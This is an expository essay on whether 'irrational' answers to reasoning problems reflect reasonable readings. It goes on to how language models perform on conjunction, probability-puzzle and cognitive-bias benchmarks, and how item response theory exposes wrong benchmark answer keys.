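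Fisher makes much the same point as Adler about people who do read "200" as "at least 200". The reading makes their choices sensible, but it excuses them only if the words really mean that here. Linguists disagree about this. Some hold that "200" means "at least 200" and that hearers infer "exactly" because the speaker didn't give a higher number. Others think that number words are ambiguous, with "exactly" as the dominant sense, or that they have no definite meaning until the context supplies one. The original problem's instruction to assume that the figures are "exact scientific estimates" doesn't settle the matter, because "exact" favors one reading and "estimates" the other.

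If the "at least" reading were a failure of understanding, less able people should adopt it more often. *When Half Is at Least 50%* (Mandel and Kelly, 2024) tested this in three experiments with 2,088 people. Participants read forecasts about a group of 1,000, such as "It is likely that half of these civilians will survive", and estimated the exact number of survivors. Someone who reads "half" as "at least half" should answer more than 500, or fewer than 500 if the forecast is that half will die. Most participants' estimates fitted this reading. These participants were no less coherent than the others in their other probability judgments, and on some measures they were slightly more numerate and open-minded.

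In the third experiment, the correlations with numeracy and open-mindedness were only about .1, so they are evidence that the reading isn't a deficiency, but not that it is the better one. When asked directly what "half" meant, about 40% of people in that experiment said "roughly half" and at most a quarter said "at least half". Many people may therefore start from "about half" and lean upward, without treating the figure as a firm minimum.

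### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, defend people who respond to framing, and their defense doesn't assume that anyone misread the question. Someone can understand both descriptions exactly and still learn something from the speaker's choice between them. Sher and McKenzie call two descriptions information equivalent when a listener can't draw any inference relevant to the decision from that choice. They argue that responding differently to two descriptions is irrational only if the descriptions are information equivalent, and that logically equivalent descriptions may not be.

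Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the idea with ground beef. "75% lean" suggests that ground beef is usually less lean than this, and "25% fat" suggests that it is usually less fatty. Suppose a shopper abroad thinks beef with 25% fat is equally likely to be leaner or fattier than usual there. If sellers mention the lean share rather than the fat share 80% of the time when the beef is leaner than usual and 40% of the time when it is fattier, then "75% lean" should raise the shopper's confidence that the beef is leaner than usual to 67%, and "25% fat" should lower it to 25%. So it isn't a mistake for the shopper to treat the wording as evidence and prefer the beef labeled "75% lean".

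The disease problem is harder for this account to explain. Participants already know that 600 people are expected to die, so they don't need to infer what is normal from the wording. In the first version, the descriptions of both programs use the word "saved", so people can't infer from that word alone that the speaker recommends one over the other. They might still infer a recommendation when the speaker describes the sure option only by its survivors. One could test this by telling people that a coin toss had determined the wording. If the effect depends on what people infer from the speaker's choice of words, it should then disappear.

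### Telling a reasonable reading from a mistake

The least contested criterion is whether the reading fits the words. Treating the selection-task cards as a sample doesn't fit when the instructions ask only about "these cards". Reading "200" as "at least 200" is harder to rule out, because people do use numbers that way, though linguists disagree about how much contextual support that reading needs.

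It also matters whether the context requires the reading, merely allows it or rules it out. A person who adopts a required reading has understood the speaker, even if an experimenter marks the answer wrong. A reading that the context rules out is an error. The dispute is about the large number of readings that the context allows but doesn't require. Adler wants the context to do more than encourage a reading, while Hilton would give weight to what participants can normally assume about an experimenter. What a context requires also depends on what the hearer should already know, as with the two children and the sticks.

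Researchers can explain the alternative reading and see whether the person keeps the original one. Adler does this when teaching students, who often take "Jones does not believe that Marcia is in Italy" to mean that Jones believes she is somewhere else. Adler brings out the difference through judgments the students already make. They would presumably agree, for example, that someone who has never heard of Marcia has no belief about where she is. The students can then see that they were wrong by their own standards. This criterion is more contested, because people may give in to an authority and an explanation can add information. Fisher notes that people typically treat the two versions of the disease problem as equivalent once they have seen both. But anyone who has read that 200 of the 600 will be saved and that 400 will die can work out that the numbers are exact, so changing one's reading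 at that point doesn't show that the earlier one was unreasonable.

The most contested criterion is whether the reading serves the person's purposes. Many philosophers and economists think that rationality is only about choosing means to one's ends, and would not judge how someone describes the options. Even those who would judge it have to distinguish a good habit from a good decision in a particular case. Adler's example is the advice to temper confidence in one's own marriage with the divorce rate. If both partners made a habit of this, each might hold back because the other did, and the marriage would suffer. That doesn't mean they should never consult the divorce rate, for instance when making a bet. Similarly, it is usually right to expect what a speaker tells you to be relevant, but wrong to keep expecting this when the details of the case count against it.

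The circle of trades in the two-bet case costs money, so anyone who wants money has a reason to change how they see the options. Stanovich and West expected that few disputed readings could be shown to do such harm. Reading "200" as "at least 200" does a participant no harm in a questionnaire, but a health official who reads a real forecast that way could order too few hospital beds.

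## What language models do on the same kinds of problem

Language models learn from text that includes many discussions of the Linda problem. A model that answers "bank teller" may be applying the conjunction rule or repeating a solution from its training text.

Early models often got the classic problems wrong. In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a battery of tests from cognitive psychology, and it chose the feminist bank teller, as most people do. Other researchers found mistakes unlike those people typically make, such as sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer. Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues tested OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 and found that human-like intuitive errors became more common as the models grew, up to GPT-3, and then largely disappeared in the ChatGPT models. GPT-4 got more than 90% of the answers right.

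Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, gave the latest commercial models the familiar versions of classic tests and no longer saw the errors that earlier studies had reported. They mention this in passing and give no figures. They also tested the models on well-known probability paradoxes, and the scores were nearly perfect on all but one.

### Right answers to familiar questions

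Changing details that don't affect a problem's logic can help show whether a model recognizes the problem or reasons about it. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) asked models each of 500 new conjunction questions twice, once after a worked example of the original Linda problem and once after the same example about someone called Bob. All nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, did worse after the Bob example. The name "Linda" apparently helped them identify the kind of question that followed.

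Models also erred more often when a question was about Taylor Swift than about someone called Lauren. This is weaker evidence of mere recognition, because people might well do the same. A famous name creates a vivid impression, much as Linda's description does.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports a more extreme result from an October 2026 test, which gave a model called Jev two versions of a conjunction problem. Both versions asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original version correctly in all 500 runs and an edited version incorrectly in all 500 runs. Reversing the order of the options never changed its choice. On average, Jev gave the right answer a probability of about 90% in the original version and less than 3% in the edited one. These results rule out occasional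 mistakes as the explanation for the wrong answers, but they don't show how often Jev fails on conjunction problems in general, because the test used only one question of each kind.

Avena and colleagues used a wider range of problems. They tested models from eight companies, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 textbook exercises in probability but only 59% on 20 problems with tempting wrong answers. The best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 84% on the second set. Those problems may also be harder in other ways, so a comparison between famous paradoxes and retold versions with the same mathematics is more informative. Accuracy on the retold versions was more than 20% lower on average. Some models still identified the original problem, so the drop might have been larger with better disguises.

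One of the retold problems resembles the Monty Hall problem but has the opposite answer. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch. The first pick is wrong two times out of three, so switching wins that often.

In the altered version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep because its owner will pay a fortune for it. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens one of the other two doors to reveal a sheep, choosing at random if both hide one. It turns out to be the ordinary sheep. If the contestant's door hides the valuable sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the chance was 50%. The contestant is therefore twice as likely to have the valuable sheep as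 the car and should keep the first door, but several models recommended switching.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made "unpuzzles" by slightly editing 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. For example, one classic puzzle asks how to find the single counterfeit among 12 coins by using a balance three times. In the unpuzzle, all 12 coins are counterfeit.

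The altered Linda problem keeps the original description and adds that Linda is active in the feminist movement. The question is whether she is more probably a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. The second option is certain because the description states it. The conjunction rule is irrelevant because neither option includes the other. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, nevertheless explained the conjunction fallacy, quoted the two options from the original problem, and concluded that "bank teller" was more probable.

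The table shows how often some of the models failed.

| Model | Wrong on the original puzzles | Wrong on the unpuzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.6% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o | 24.7% | 80.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.7% | 51.5% |
| o1 | 13.3% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12.4% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.2% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 12.4% | 25.8% |

Of o1's 39 wrong answers to the unpuzzles, 22 reproduced the solution to the original puzzle almost exactly, and another 10 contained other material from it.

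Some of the right answers came from bad reasoning. One unpuzzle asks whether 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island could all end up the same color, if two of different colors both turn the third color when they meet. They could, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both will turn maroon. The original puzzle has 13 purple chameleons instead of 15, and a standard proof shows that they can never all match. On the unpuzzle, o1 went through that proof and answered yes because it didn't rule out an all-maroon island, which isn't enough to show that one is possible.

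Malek and colleagues gave 64 of the unpuzzles a new setting to check whether the models could solve such easy problems. The chameleons, for instance, became football fans who change teams. Every model did better on these versions. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 33% to 52%, o1's from 50% to 59% and o3's from 75% to 80%. This suggests that the resemblance to a famous puzzle caused some of the failures.

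However, the way the researchers chose the problems exaggerates the gaps. Their instructions told editors to check that large models got an unpuzzle wrong, and to change it again if the models got it right. When a model rewrote an unpuzzle for the new setting, the researchers had it try again if it couldn't solve its own version. The failure rates therefore don't measure how often models fail ordinary easy questions. They may also overstate the progress of newer models, if the editors mostly checked the puzzles against older models.

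Researchers can also test reasoning without famous puzzles by checking whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 30%, the chance of a late train at 80% if it rains, and the chance of a late train at 20% if it doesn't. By the law of total probability, the overall chance of a late train must be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%, so a model that answers 55% when asked directly is incoherent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) reports that seven leading models differed about 4.5-fold in how coherent they were by this standard. Persistent incoherence was confined to particular questions, was unrelated to how long the model reasoned, and was a sign that the answers were also inaccurate.

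### How models read "if"

A model can reason correctly and still misunderstand what a speaker means. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) separated these two abilities by comparing how 313 people and 25 models interpreted sentences with "if" in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish.

They used two kinds of sentence. In the first kind, such as the offer to pay someone for mowing the lawn, people usually take "if" to mean "only if". The second kind, such as "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven", doesn't suggest that the pizza is there only if you're hungry. In textbook logic both kinds have the same form, and neither implies anything about what happens when the first part is false.

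Each item gave a short context, an irrelevant detail and a sentence with "if", then asked whether the second part of the sentence was true. In the control items, the first part was true and the context also showed whether the second was true. In the critical items, the first part was false. In one of these, nobody had mowed the lawn, and Mary had said Paul would get €50 if he mowed it. The question was whether, based on what Mary said, Paul got €50. In another, John was not hungry, and Mary said that if he was hungry, there was pizza in the oven. The question was whether there was pizza in the oven.

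The researchers counted "no" as correct for the money item and "yes" for the pizza item. People gave the expected answer more than 88% of the time on items like the money one and 57% of the time on items like the pizza one. They evidently used a sentence's content to decide how its two parts were connected, though they disagreed about the pizza items. The sample was somewhat selective, because the researchers had excluded people who reported language disorders or identified as neurodivergent.

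The researchers tested the models in October and November 2025. The models did as well as people on the control items but much worse on the critical ones. Twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, applied textbook logic to both kinds of sentence. Another eight, including Llama 3.3 and Grok 4 Fast, treated every "if" as "only if". Llama 3.3 gave the expected answer to 97% of the items about offers like Mary's but only 17% of those like the pizza one. The language made little difference, and models built for reasoning did no better than the rest.

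Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the more literal models, gave the expected answer to 11% of the first kind of item and 3% of the second. The expected answer was always no for the first kind and always yes for the second, so Gemini must usually have given some other answer, presumably that Mary's sentence doesn't settle the matter. The more literal models' scores need careful interpretation because that answer is logically correct.

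These results therefore mostly reflect differences in how the problem is interpreted. In the Linda problem, researchers mark people wrong for reading too much into the words, whereas here they marked models wrong for reading too little into them. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) defines a reasoning failure broadly enough to cover both, since it includes answers that are illogical and answers that ignore the context.

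By Adler's standard, a reading is mandatory only if the context requires it. Most people took Mary's offer to mean that Paul went unpaid, so a model that doesn't draw this conclusion is probably missing something she meant to convey. This is harder to say about the pizza example, because 43% of people's answers also differed from the expected one.

### Eight biases in 45 models

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest tests of bias in language models. Psychologists helped write 220 scenarios covering eight biases. The researchers produced 25 variants of each scenario, asked every variant at five levels of detail, and collected more than 2.8 million answers from 45 models. The average share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

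Larger models generally gave fewer biased answers. This trend is clearest in the seven versions of Qwen 2.5, because they differ mainly in their number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training.

| Parameters, in billions | Biased answers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.3% |
| 1.5 | 54.4% |
| 3 | 40.5% |
| 7 | 38.9% |
| 14 | 33.7% |
| 32 | 30.6% |
| 72 | 30.6% |

More detailed prompts slightly reduced biased answers across all models, from 39.0% to 34.5%. Some of the longer prompts also told the model to be objective and fair, so the extra detail may not account for the whole reduction. The effect varied between biases. Availability bias, judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, fell from 27.8% to 12.9%. Overattribution, blaming people's behavior on their character rather than their situation, rose from 33.3% to as much as 47.7%. Knipper and colleagues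 suggest that the added detail drew more attention to the misleading parts of the overattribution scenarios.

Some of the biased answers are plain mistakes. In one example, a patient chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first is better on any reasonable reading of the question, because 89% of that surgeon's patients survive.

Other answers may be sensible if the question is read differently. In one item, the models had to choose who was more likely to be a photographer: Benjamin, who wore a baggy designer shirt and had tattoos, James, who was formally dressed, or either one. Google's Gemma 2 chose Benjamin, with the caveat that clothing has no definitive link to a profession, and the researchers counted this as biased. "Either" is right if the question is whether clothing is enough to establish someone's profession. But if photographers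 are even slightly more common among people who dress like Benjamin, he is more likely to be one. The item is in the representativeness category, where the models did especially badly. The researchers counted between 49% and 60% of their answers in this category as biased, depending on the level of detail.

Another example is a choice between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so the researchers treat the sure 100 as the biased choice. But a cautious person can choose the sure 100 without violating expected utility theory. In a third example, you walk into a room, people start laughing, and you have to say whether you see this as good, bad or neither. The researchers count any answer but "neither" as biased, although the question could be read as a request for your impression.

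If only the order of the options changes, a model is much less likely to be answering differently because it interpreted the question differently. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 on opinion questions. All three chose the first option between 77% and 79% of the time, compared with about 37% expected by chance. When the models compared two items, the order changed the choice in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini and 66% for Qwen. Song and colleagues attribute order effects partly to the networks' design, which lets each piece of text draw only on what came before it. They trace other biases to human errors in the training text and to feedback from human raters who share those biases.

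### What comes before the question

Most tests present a question on its own, but people usually ask a chatbot something in the middle of a conversation. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) measured how an earlier message from the user affects nine biases in eight models, most of them from 2024. They compared each model's answers to a neutral and a biased version of a scenario and scored the difference from 0 (no bias) to 1. They did this with no earlier message, with a neutral one, and with one in which the user reasoned in a biased way. The table shows four of the models.

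| Model | No earlier message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

An earlier neutral message raised the bias score in seven of the eight models, all except Claude 3.5 Haiku. Replacing it with a biased message usually lowered the score, perhaps because training had taught the models to resist obvious bias. Even then, six models were more biased than with no earlier message.

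Models also did not tend to pick up the particular bias the user had shown. Unlike the other biases, the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take) tended to get stronger in all eight models after a biased message of any kind. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that this optimism is harder to spot, because it takes the form of a short deadline rather than an extreme claim.

Part of the neutral message's effect could come from changing what the model treats as relevant, much as an earlier question can change what people take "probable" to mean in the Linda problem. The score also ignores direction, so a model that overcorrects for a bias looks as biased as one that shows it. A higher score therefore means that the model responded more strongly to the difference between the two versions, which isn't always a mistake.

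Errors are easier to identify when the question is mathematical. Avena and colleagues added a user's wrong answer to their probability problems, introduced with the words "My take". Accuracy fell by 11% on average when the user gave only the answer, and by 7% when the user also gave a faulty argument written by the researchers. It fell by 34% when the argument came from another model that had got the problem wrong. Every model did worse, and step-by-step reasoning did not clearly help.

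### What a failure shows about ability

Malek and colleagues conclude from the unpuzzles that models imitate their training data rather than truly reason. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) urge caution about such inferences. These inferences assume that anyone with a general ability should succeed at every task that requires only that ability, so if a model fails one of these tasks, its earlier successes probably had some other source. A tutor would reason this way about a student who did well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's.

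Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this is sometimes a good inference, but only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. Like Cohen, they distinguish competence from performance on a given occasion, as Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf had done for language models in 2024. For example, models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". They receive text in chunks called tokens, which for this word might be "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters. The failure therefore has more to do with the form of the input than with an inability to count.

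People's failures are open to the same interpretation. Almost everyone gets the order of the probabilities right when the Linda problem is given without her description, so nobody concludes from the problem that people can't judge the probability of a conjunction. People can also give a stock answer to an altered question. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although Noah built the Ark. Models have done much the same with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash that injures his son, and the surgeon says, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died in the crash.

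The unpuzzles fit this argument better than they fit the conclusion that Malek and colleagues drew. If a model solves a retold problem but not the version that resembles a famous puzzle, it has some of the required ability, and the memorized solution is getting in the way. However, this defense has the same weakness that Kahneman saw in defenses of human rationality: some excuse is always available. Each excuse therefore needs its own test. For example, if tokens cause the miscounted r's, putting spaces between the letters should help.

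Some failures look more like a computational limitation. In another of their tasks, Malek and colleagues gave models a logical formula and asked which of four assignments of "true" and "false" to its parts made the whole formula true. With formulas up to four levels deep, o1 was always right. At eight levels it was right 73% of the time, and at 12 levels only 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. The rules are the same at every depth, so o1 could apply them, but not reliably over a long calculation. People's accuracy would presumably fall too if they had to do the task in their heads.

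Neither Jev's 500 right answers to the original conjunction problem nor its 500 wrong answers to the edited one establish whether it can apply the conjunction rule. A better test would use many unfamiliar conjunction problems and vary how well the added detail fits the description. If Jev answered wrongly only when the detail fitted well, it would be making the same mistake most people make about Linda.

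## How the answer key of a benchmark should be set

A larger set of conjunction problems would still need an answer key, and whoever writes the key has to take a side in the disputes about human reasoning. An answer could count as right by at least four standards: a formal norm implies it, most people give it, it fits what a reasonable user would have meant, or it is the best the system could do with its resources.

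### One question under four keys

Suppose a benchmark contains this item. Rosa grew up on a farm, studied ecology and spends her weekends restoring wetlands. Which is more probable: (a) Rosa works in a bank, or (b) Rosa works in a bank and gives money to an environmental charity? Assume that of 100 women like Rosa, ten work in a bank, and nine of those ten give to such a charity.

The answer is (a) by the formal norm, because ten is more than nine. Anyone can check this without a survey, and a model can get it right even if most people get it wrong. The formal norm is therefore the obvious key for mathematics, where a bad proof is bad however many readers accept it. But the conjunction rule doesn't determine what (a) means. If (a) means that Rosa works in a bank and doesn't give to charity, it is true of only one woman in 100, and the same probability theory makes (b) the right answer.

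If people treat Rosa as they treat Linda, most will choose (b), and a key based on agreement with people would mark (a) wrong. This is the right key for a model that is supposed to predict how people will answer a survey. It also suits questions about what words convey, since that depends on how people use them. But the key includes people's mistakes, so a model that reasons better than most people gets a lower score.

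In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) offer a deeper reason to score models by human standards. They argue that being rational means meeting a community's standards of justification, which vary between cultures and academic disciplines. If so, there is no universal norm on which to base a formal key. But the theory gives little support to a key based on a simple poll, because the most common answer in a community may not meet that community's standards. The physicians who broke the conjunction rule, for example, were dismayed when they saw their errors, so they had gone wrong by their own standards.

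What a reasonable user would mean depends on who is asking. A student who pastes Rosa's problem from a statistics worksheet wants (a). Someone gossiping about a new neighbor may take the bank job for granted and want to know whether she is likely to give to charity. An assistant could answer both by saying that (a) is more probable because it includes (b), but that if Rosa does work in a bank, she probably gives to charity. A key based on what a reasonable user would mean suits assistants best, because a correct answer to a question the user didn't ask is of little use. But applying it requires evidence about what users mean, and a question printed without context provides hardly any.

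Adjusting the standard to a system's resources changes whether the system should have worked out which statement is more probable, but the correct answer stays the same. Such a standard is easier to apply to models than to people, because a model's reasoning can be priced, and it helps in deciding how long a model should reason. It works badly as an answer key, because two models could give the same false answer and only one would lose points. The adjustment hardly matters in Rosa's case, since few models are too small to compare two short statements.

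It therefore seems best to score correctness and the sensible use of resources separately. Choosing among the other three keys is harder, and benchmark designers can easily mix them without noticing.

### Keys borrowed from research on human bias

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4o, on questionnaires, reasoning problems and games taken from research on people. It converted the results to scores from 0 (least rational) to 1 (most rational). The conjunction problems came from the study by Burgoyne and colleagues, and most of the other individual tests also came from earlier research, along with their answer keys.

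Many of the prompts include the instruction "act like a participant in this survey". A typical participant gets the Linda problem wrong, so a model that follows this instruction should get it wrong too. The instruction suggests that answers should be judged by how well they match people's answers, but Zhou and colleagues score them by the formal norm.

Some borrowed answer keys are safe. In one base-rate problem, the participants in a study are 995 nurses and five doctors. One of them, John, is 34, lives in a nice house in a fancy neighborhood and is very interested in politics. Is he more likely to be a nurse or a doctor? The answer "nurse" is wrong only if men like John are more than 199 times as common among doctors as among nurses. Even if they were 60 times as common, the odds that he is a doctor would be 300 to 995, a chance of 23%. The answer key for the question about Kurt, the Wall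 Street banker in the Armani suit, was much less safe.

Other answer keys count a preference as a mistake. One question offers a lottery with an even chance of winning $80 or losing $50, which is worth $15 on average. Zhou and colleagues count less loss aversion as more rational, so by their standard a model should accept. But expected utility theory allows people to value an extra dollar less as they get richer. If the value of money grows with the logarithm of a person's wealth, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed, anyone with less than about $133 should refuse. On the risk questionnaires, however, a model scores as more rational if it takes fewer risks, although expected utility theory doesn't require people to seek risks or to avoid them.

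The benchmark also counts greater patience about money as more rational. No formal norm sets the correct degree of patience, and waiting can be a mistake. Someone who earns 5% on savings should take $100 today over $103 in a year, because the $100 will have grown to $105 by then.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 40 points each if both cooperate and 25 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the other player 12. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so the answer key treats it as correct and scores a model by how often it defects. But Zhou and colleagues had copies of the same model play each other, and copies tend to choose alike. Decision theorists disagree about whether a player should take this into account, since one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. If a player should,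 cooperating earns more points on average once the chance that both copies choose alike exceeds 72%.

Most of the models scored below people on such games, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the games' complexity. An inclination to cooperate would also lower the scores, and the models showed one in the part of the benchmark where cooperation earns points. The two parts are consistent, because cooperation can be an equilibrium when a game has no fixed end. But an average over both would be a poor measure of how rational a model is.

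On the questionnaires, a model gets a higher rationality score for agreeing that it frequently examines its feelings, but there is no agreed way to check whether that is true of a model. It also gets a higher score for saying that it suppresses its emotions, although James Gross and Oliver John, who developed the questionnaire that asks about this, found that people who habitually suppress their emotions have worse relationships and lower well-being.

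Zhou and colleagues checked for memorization by changing names and numbers in three of the tests, and scores stayed similar. For example, GPT-4o scored 0.882 both times, and DeepSeek-V2.5 dropped from 0.647 to 0.588. All these scores are multiples of 1/17, so the check seems to have used only 17 questions, with DeepSeek-V2.5 getting one fewer right after the changes. That is too few questions to rule out memorization, and a famous puzzle is easy to recognize even with new names and numbers.

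### Using the models' answers to check the key

Reviewing every key by hand is slow because a benchmark can contain thousands of questions. Funder's professor rechecks a question when the strong students miss it, and researchers now do the same with benchmarks. They suspect an item's key when models that do better on the rest of the test do worse on that item.

The simplest measure is the item-total correlation:

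r = Cov(X, S) / (σ_X σ_S)

X is 1 if a model's answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't, S is the model's score on the whole test, and each σ is a standard deviation. It is often better to leave the item out of S, because the item correlates with itself.

Item response theory replaces the total score with an estimated ability, θ. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a model's answer matches the key is

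P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of matching the key. The discrimination a measures how steeply that chance rises around b. With a = 1, the chance is 73% for a model one unit above b and 88% for a model two units above it.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) shows why a negative correlation is a warning sign. People who rank models by average score assume that this one number captures what matters about each model. If it does, and if a model's answers are otherwise independent, every item must follow the formula above with the same a, so that items differ only in difficulty. The chance of success then rises with θ on every item, so models that succeed on one item tend to succeed on the others, and each item should correlate positively with the total. Unless it is due to chance,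 a negative correlation means that the item is faulty or that the test measures more than one thing.

For example, a benchmark asks for the original price of a shirt that costs $50 after a 20% discount. The right answer is $62.50, since 80% of $62.50 is $50. But the author of the key added 20% to $50 and entered $60. Ten models answer, and weaker models often make the same mistake as the author:

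| Score on the other questions | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | $60 | $60 | $62.50 | $60 | $60 | $62.50 | $60 | $62.50 | $62.50 | $62.50 |
| Matches the key | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The five models that match the key have a mean score of 54 on the other questions, and the five that don't match it have a mean score of 71. The correlation between matching the key and the score on the other questions is −0.59. Correcting the key reverses every model's mark on this question, so the correlation becomes +0.59.

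Ten models are too few for a real audit. If ability had no effect on which models matched an item's key, and half of them matched it, a correlation this low would occur by chance about one time in 20. A benchmark of 1,000 such items would produce about 50 false alarms.

### What the audits found

Truong and colleagues audited nine benchmarks, using the answers of 40 to 91 models on each. They ranked the items by how weakly success on each correlated with success on the others, then had people with relevant knowledge, such as licensed medical professionals for the medical questions, check the top 50 in each benchmark. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the 50 had a real flaw.

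Some questions had wrong keys, and others allowed several readings. In many cases the question and key were fine but the grading program was faulty. On one arithmetic question it accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". In a safety test that used slang, "bird" meant a woman, and models did better if they misunderstood the word and wrote about actual birds. A Thai exam asked how many nouns a passage contained. The answer was seven, but scanning software had turned the numeral for seven into a three, so none of the options was right.

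Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, examined 20,986 items from seven benchmarks with 114 models. They used a four-parameter version of the formula:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the chance of matching the key at very low ability, and d is the chance at very high ability. On a good item, d should be close to 1. After estimating each model's ability, Land and Bikel fitted every item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. If the fit with d = 0 explains the answers better, stronger models match the key less often, and the item is suspect. They ranked items by the difference

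Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

where ℓ is the average logarithm of the probability that the fitted curve gives to each model's result.

The shirt question shows roughly how this works. Suppose a falling curve gives each of the five weaker models an 80% chance of matching the key and each of the five stronger ones a 20% chance. The probability of the pattern in the table is then 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or 0.0067. A rising curve can't fit the pattern much better than a flat 50% chance for every model, which gives 0.5¹⁰, or 0.00098. The pattern is therefore about seven times as probable under the falling curve. Δℓ is the natural logarithm of this ratio divided by the number of models, or about 0.19, so the question would go on the list for review.

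Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong key, leaving aside items where the best answer was a matter of taste. Of all 874 items with a positive Δℓ, 81% either had a wrong key or had a best answer that was a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the rest. Some errors came from mechanical rules, such as marking a response correct because it had the required format. Others came from older benchmarks, whose questions had been reused without anyone rechecking the answers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 42.6% reused at least some items from existing ones.

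The 95% figure calls for some caution because GPT-5.4, itself one of the 114 models, decided which keys were wrong after reading other models' arguments for and against each. Leaving it out of the 114 hardly changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out mistakes that all strong models share. The method also needs many models. With only seven, the share of wrong keys among the 100 most suspicious items fell from 98% to 71%.

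### Where models differ from students

Students taking an exam have read different books and had different teachers, so when the best of them agree on an answer, their agreement is fairly independent evidence that it is correct. Models learn from much of the same text. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on questions about images. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% expected by chance. A hundred models may therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred students. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, which helps, but models from different organizations still learn from many of the same web pages.

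Strong models can also converge on the same wrong answer. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of 165 graduate-level science questions that experts had written and checked. The weaker models more or less guessed on these six, while the stronger ones mostly chose the same plausible wrong option. This resembles Kahneman's account of the cab problem, in which abler people favor the more plausible of two wrong answers. Land and Bikel accept that the models' answers alone can't show whether such a question misleads strong models or has a wrong key.

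Memorization can hide a bad key, because a model that saw the benchmark during training may repeat the keyed answer even when it is wrong. Land and Bikel found that one model, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with 78% of the apparently wrong keys in one group of benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. They suspect that it had trained on overlapping data or been tuned too closely to these benchmarks, but couldn't inspect its training data. If most strong models had done the same, the wrong keys would have looked sound. *Jais 3* (2026) describes an audit of Arabic benchmarks that reviews only items that at least one strong model missed, so a wrong key that all of them match goes unnoticed.

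Models may also agree on a literal reading because so many textbooks teach it. *VakyArth* (2026) tested four models on what speakers of Indian languages imply. Literal readings made up 59.1% of the models' wrong answers, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. In *PILAPS* (2026), literal readings made up 79% of eight models' wrong answers on short English examples and 52% on longer dialogues.

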